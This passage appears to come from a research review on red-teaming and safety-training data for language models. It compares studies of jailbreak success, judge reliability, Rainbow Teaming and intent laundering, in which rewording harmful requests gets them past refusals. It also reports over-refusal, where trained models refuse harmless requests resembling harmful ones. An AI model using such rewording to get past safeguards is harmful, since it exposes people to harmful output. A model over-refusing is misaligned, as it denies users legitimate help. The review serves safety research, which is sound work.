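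Someone also has to judge whether each rewritten request is still harmful. A request about fake invoices may become an ordinary bookkeeping question that a model should answer once every sign of bad intent is removed. But this would have to happen very often to explain the result. Even if half of the AdvBench rewrites had become harmless and the judge had wrongly counted all of them as successes, models would still have given harmful responses to about 75% of the rest.

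The measured success rate also depends on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same responses from two Llama models under two known attacks. The weaker attack's success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. The other attack scored far higher with all eight judges, but on the Llama 3 responses the gap between the attacks ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points. With a different judge, the rise reported in *Intent Laundering* would therefore probably still be large, but it might be tens of points larger or smaller.

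This is good evidence that a low score on a blatant test is a poor guide to how a model handles subtler requests. The experiment changed only the test prompts, so it doesn't show that drifted training data caused the weakness.

### What models learn to refuse

Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each harmful training request, so that a request for a fake-invoice scheme might become one about sending invoices. They checked that GPT-4o would answer the remaining request, then tested whether a newly trained model would refuse it.

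An uncensored version of Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless remainders before training, and all of them after training only on harmful requests paired with refusals. That result is weak evidence by itself, because the model may have been refusing nearly everything. It also refused 96% of versions that GPT-4o had reworded very loosely.

A second, more informative run also trained the model on ordinary harmless requests with helpful answers, which carried 80% of the weight. The model refused 71% of the remainders but only 45% of the loosest rewordings. Refusal therefore depended partly on how closely a request resembled the harmful training prompts, even when the request was no longer harmful.

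Xue and colleagues then replaced the about 22,000 ordinary harmless requests with 248 that closely matched the harmful ones. The table compares the two choices on JailbreakBench, which has a harmful half and a harmless half written in the same format. The last column is the refusal rate on the harmful half minus the refusal rate on the harmless half.

| Model (uncensored version) | Training | Harmless requests used | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Gap |
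|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | none | none | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| Llama 3 | example answers | ordinary | 100% | 96% | 4 |
| Llama 3 | example answers | matched | 97% | 56% | 41 |
| Llama 3 | reinforcement learning | ordinary | 100% | 67% | 33 |
| Llama 3 | reinforcement learning | matched | 95% | 18% | 77 |
| Qwen 2.5 | none | none | 22% | 6% | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 | example answers | ordinary | 100% | 90% | 10 |
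| Qwen 2.5 | example answers | matched | 99% | 75% | 24 |

Both models refused every harmful request after training on example answers and ordinary harmless requests, but they became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Matched harmless requests helped in all three comparisons. A developer with a limited budget may gain more from a few hundred good matched requests than from a better spread of harmful prompts.

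The study shows that models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. This makes it likely that they also answer harmful requests that lack the familiar wording, but the study doesn't test that, and it is the result that matters most for this question. The study also used a program that detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so it would have missed a polite evasion.

*Safety Mirage* (2025) comes closer, using models that take images as well as text. Safety training cut the attack success rate of one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 49% to under 1% on one test, but a trivial change of wording brought it back to 49%. On a second test, the same change raised the trained model's rate from 0% to 20%. The training still helped somewhat, as the untrained model's rates with the changed wording were 91% and 86% on the two tests. *Safety Mirage* attributes the weakness to false associations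 between surface wording and safety labels, but these figures do not compare models trained on more and less varied prompts.

### Training on the results of a search

The best-known attempt to make a model safer with varied synthetic prompts is part of Rainbow Teaming, the quality-diversity search described earlier. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2 7B and collected 1,500 prompts. They used a larger Llama model to write safe refusals to the 1,200 prompts from 12 of the runs. They then trained Llama 2 7B on these pairs and kept the other 300 prompts for testing.

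| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on the 300 held-out prompts, GPT-4 as judge | 92% | 0.3% |
| The same, Llama Guard as judge | 95% | 0.7% |
| Attack success of a different method, on JailbreakBench | 14% | 0% |
| Attack success of a fresh Rainbow Teaming search | 92% | 39% |
| Accuracy on grade-school mathematics | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 41.2% | 40.5% |
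| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 0.518 | 0.513 |

The first and fourth rows show why low attack success on a developer's own generated prompts is weak evidence of safety. The held-out prompts were new to the trained model, but they came from the same generator and grid as the training prompts, and from a search against the same target. A model could learn to recognise their style and refuse nearly all of them. When the researchers repeated the search on the trained model, they still found prompts that worked for 39% of the grid.

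The fall from 92% to 39% is a real improvement, because the new search could adapt to the trained model. The fall from 14% to 0% under a different attack method also suggests that the model learned something more general, although 14% was already low. Training seems to have done little harm to the model's performance on mathematics and knowledge questions. Those questions seldom resemble harmful requests, so the tests would not show whether the model had begun refusing harmless questions about drugs or fraud.

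We can't tell from the experiment whether variety was responsible, because Samvelyan and colleagues didn't train a second model on 1,200 less varied prompts. They could have produced such a set by switching off the search's wording check, and a copy of the model trained on it would have been a good control.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) did include a control in *Forewarned is Forearmed*. Their method, ReverseGen, repeatedly trains a generator on prompts that made the target model fail. They trained the target, Vicuna 7B, on the resulting prompts. For comparison, they trained it on prompts from a generator that had only learned to imitate existing harmful requests.

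| Training prompts for Vicuna 7B | Same source as the starting prompts | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.36% | 3.46% | 24% |
| OpenLLaMA 3B, imitation only | 1.41% | 1.15% | 4% |
| OpenLLaMA 3B, trained on failures | 2.16% | 0.38% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B, imitation only | 2.07% | 0.77% | 6% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on failures | 1.60% | 0.38% | 0% |

The figures are rates of harmful responses. Most of the improvement came from having any harmful prompts to train on. The imitation-only sets cut the rate on MaliciousInstruct from 24% to 4% or 6%. Training the generator on failures reduced the rate further on the two outside tests, but on AdvBench the difference was two to four of the 520 prompts.

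ReverseGen makes prompts more effective, which is different from spreading them over more kinds of harm, so even a large advantage would have been weak evidence about category drift. A model that had only learned to refuse AdvBench's trigger words would also do well on that test. Outside safety training, detoxifiers trained on synthetic text did worse than those trained on human text, but this result is also hard to attribute to category drift because the training sets differed in several ways at once.

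### Does refusal carry over to other categories?

A researcher would test whether category drift matters by itself by training two copies of a model on the same number of harmful prompts, with one category missing from the second set. Comparing the two copies on the missing category would show how much its prompts had contributed. A limited search found few experiments close to this design, and their results are mixed.

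In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), Pham, Thalanki and colleagues compared sets of safety examples that were the same size but differed in category balance. Training on ordinary instructions can weaken a model's existing safety behaviour, so they added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to the 20,000 ordinary instructions they used to train Llama 2 7B. They drew the safety examples from a single pool, either at random or in equal numbers from each harm category. The table gives attack success rates on a large outside test, with their reported margins of error.

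| Safety examples added | Random draw | Equal numbers per category |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% ± 2.5 | 49.5% ± 1.8 |
| 100 | 38.7% ± 3.3 | 37.1% ± 4.5 |
| 150 | 27.4% ± 3.7 | 23.4% ± 1.1 |
| 250 | 14.4% ± 2.1 | 13.3% ± 1.9 |
| 350 | 10.5% ± 1.4 | 10.7% ± 0.8 |
| 500 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | 8.4% ± 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 7.1% ± 0.9 | 6.4% ± 0.6 |

Balanced sets did better at six of the seven sizes, but the error margins overlap at every size. The largest gain, at 150 examples, is about the same as the gain from adding 30 more random examples. Pham and colleagues call category diversity crucial, but these figures don't support so strong a claim. Restricting the balanced set of 150 to refusals of harmful requests lowered the rate by a further three points, so the kind of response in the examples mattered nearly as much as the balance.

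The random sets may not have been very unbalanced, though. A random draw reproduces the mix of the pool, so if the pool has a moderate number of examples in every category, the draw will seldom miss one entirely. The experiment therefore shows that correcting mild imbalance helps a little, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens when a category has no prompts.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024), an earlier study of a model that handles images and text, reports that the model behaved safely on harm categories left out of its safety training.

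*Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) shows that the effect can be uneven. Part of its model trained on safe examples from four categories: drugs and weapons, psychological harm, cybercrime, and economic crime. As the number of examples per category rose from 20 to 100, one version's safety score for physical harm rose from 80.0 to 87.8, while its score for violence fell from 87.0 to 79.0. Other parts of the training may have covered physical harm and violence, so this isn't a clean test of how training affects safety in unseen categories. A developer who looked only at the average score would have missed the decline on violence.

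### The case for a few blatant examples

One can reasonably argue that drift in training data hardly matters. A capable model has already been trained on a great deal of text about fraud, weapons and market manipulation. It may need only a few examples to learn to refuse harmful requests, and may then be able to infer which requests are harmful.

*Safety at One Shot* (2026) gives this argument its most striking support. It reports that after training on harmful examples had damaged several models' safety behaviour, a single safety example repaired it, no matter how many harmful examples had been used. A possible reason is that one example is enough to estimate the main direction in which safety examples push an already safe model's parameters, as Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. But the repaired models had been safe before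 the damage, so the one example only had to restore behaviour they had already learned. A new model without safety training might need many more examples.

Models also seem to represent harm in a way that generalizes across categories. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) fitted a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, while leaving out each of 14 harm categories in turn. The probe perfectly separated harmful from harmless text in every left-out category. However, the harmful and harmless texts were easy to tell apart, and a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

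The results from Xue and colleagues also fit the argument. With the matched harmless requests, Llama 3's rate of harmful responses on *SORRY-Bench* fell from 86% to 8%, even though the researchers had chosen training data that did not overlap with their tests. This is impressive generalisation, but to other openly harmful requests, since every prompt in *SORRY-Bench* had to have a clear unsafe intention.

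Adding subtle prompts could also make a model less helpful. If a developer trains a model to refuse the second-signature question, it will refuse many bookkeepers for every fraudster. Xue and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied their harmless requests. With the closest matches, the model refused 21% of ordinary user questions and gave harmful responses to 8% of *SORRY-Bench* prompts, compared with 60% and 4% with the loosest matches. Pham and colleagues also found that adding too many safety examples made their model refuse harmless requests.

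A developer can avoid much of this downside by training the model to give limited answers to such prompts instead of refusing them. But this requires careful labeling, and wrong labels on subtle prompts could easily do more damage than leaving the prompts out.

The argument is most convincing for harms that a model can recognise once it is trained to look for them. It is less convincing for specialist harms, which the judges described earlier often missed. Blatant examples about fraud cannot teach a model why someone would ask how long an order may stand.

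### What a fair test would look like

A fair comparison would train copies of one model on four training sets of the same size. The sets would cover every combination of balanced or drifted categories with mixed or mostly blatant wording, so that the researcher could separate the effects of the two kinds of drift. A fifth set with one category missing would test whether training on the other categories transfers to it. The same people or model should write the answers for all five sets, because otherwise a difference in the answers could look like an effect of the prompts.

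The test prompts should come from a source that had no part in the training sets, such as specialists or real incidents. If the generator that produced the balanced set also writes the test, the balanced set has an unfair advantage. The specialists should not know which harms the training sets cover well.

In one experiment in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a model gave exactly the same refusal to all 200 harmless instructions it received. It would have looked perfectly safe on a test made up only of harmful prompts. Each harmful prompt therefore needs a harmless counterpart on the same topic, and the researcher should report the refusal rates for both.

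Evaluations should also report results by category and by explicitness. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results by category and shows that safety training improved refusal broadly, but that most of the remaining failures on one test involved harm to robots and property.

Such breakdowns require many prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harmful-response rates of 10% and 20% in one category, a researcher needs roughly 200 prompts per model, or somewhat fewer if both models receive the same ones. For 14 categories, that comes to 2,800 harmful prompts and as many harmless counterparts. A researcher who can't run that many should test a few categories with enough prompts in each, including at least one specialist harm.

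Researchers also need to check the judges in each category. Wan and colleagues found that one widely used judge missed 16 of the 26 Llama 3 responses that a person had labeled harmful, and that 14 of those 16 answered requests for misinformation. Another judge had no category for misinformation but flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The two judges gave opposite rankings of how vulnerable Llama 2 and Llama 3 were, while the human labels showed little difference between the models. Researchers should have people label a sample of responses from every category, then check whether the comparison between training sets holds under a second judge.
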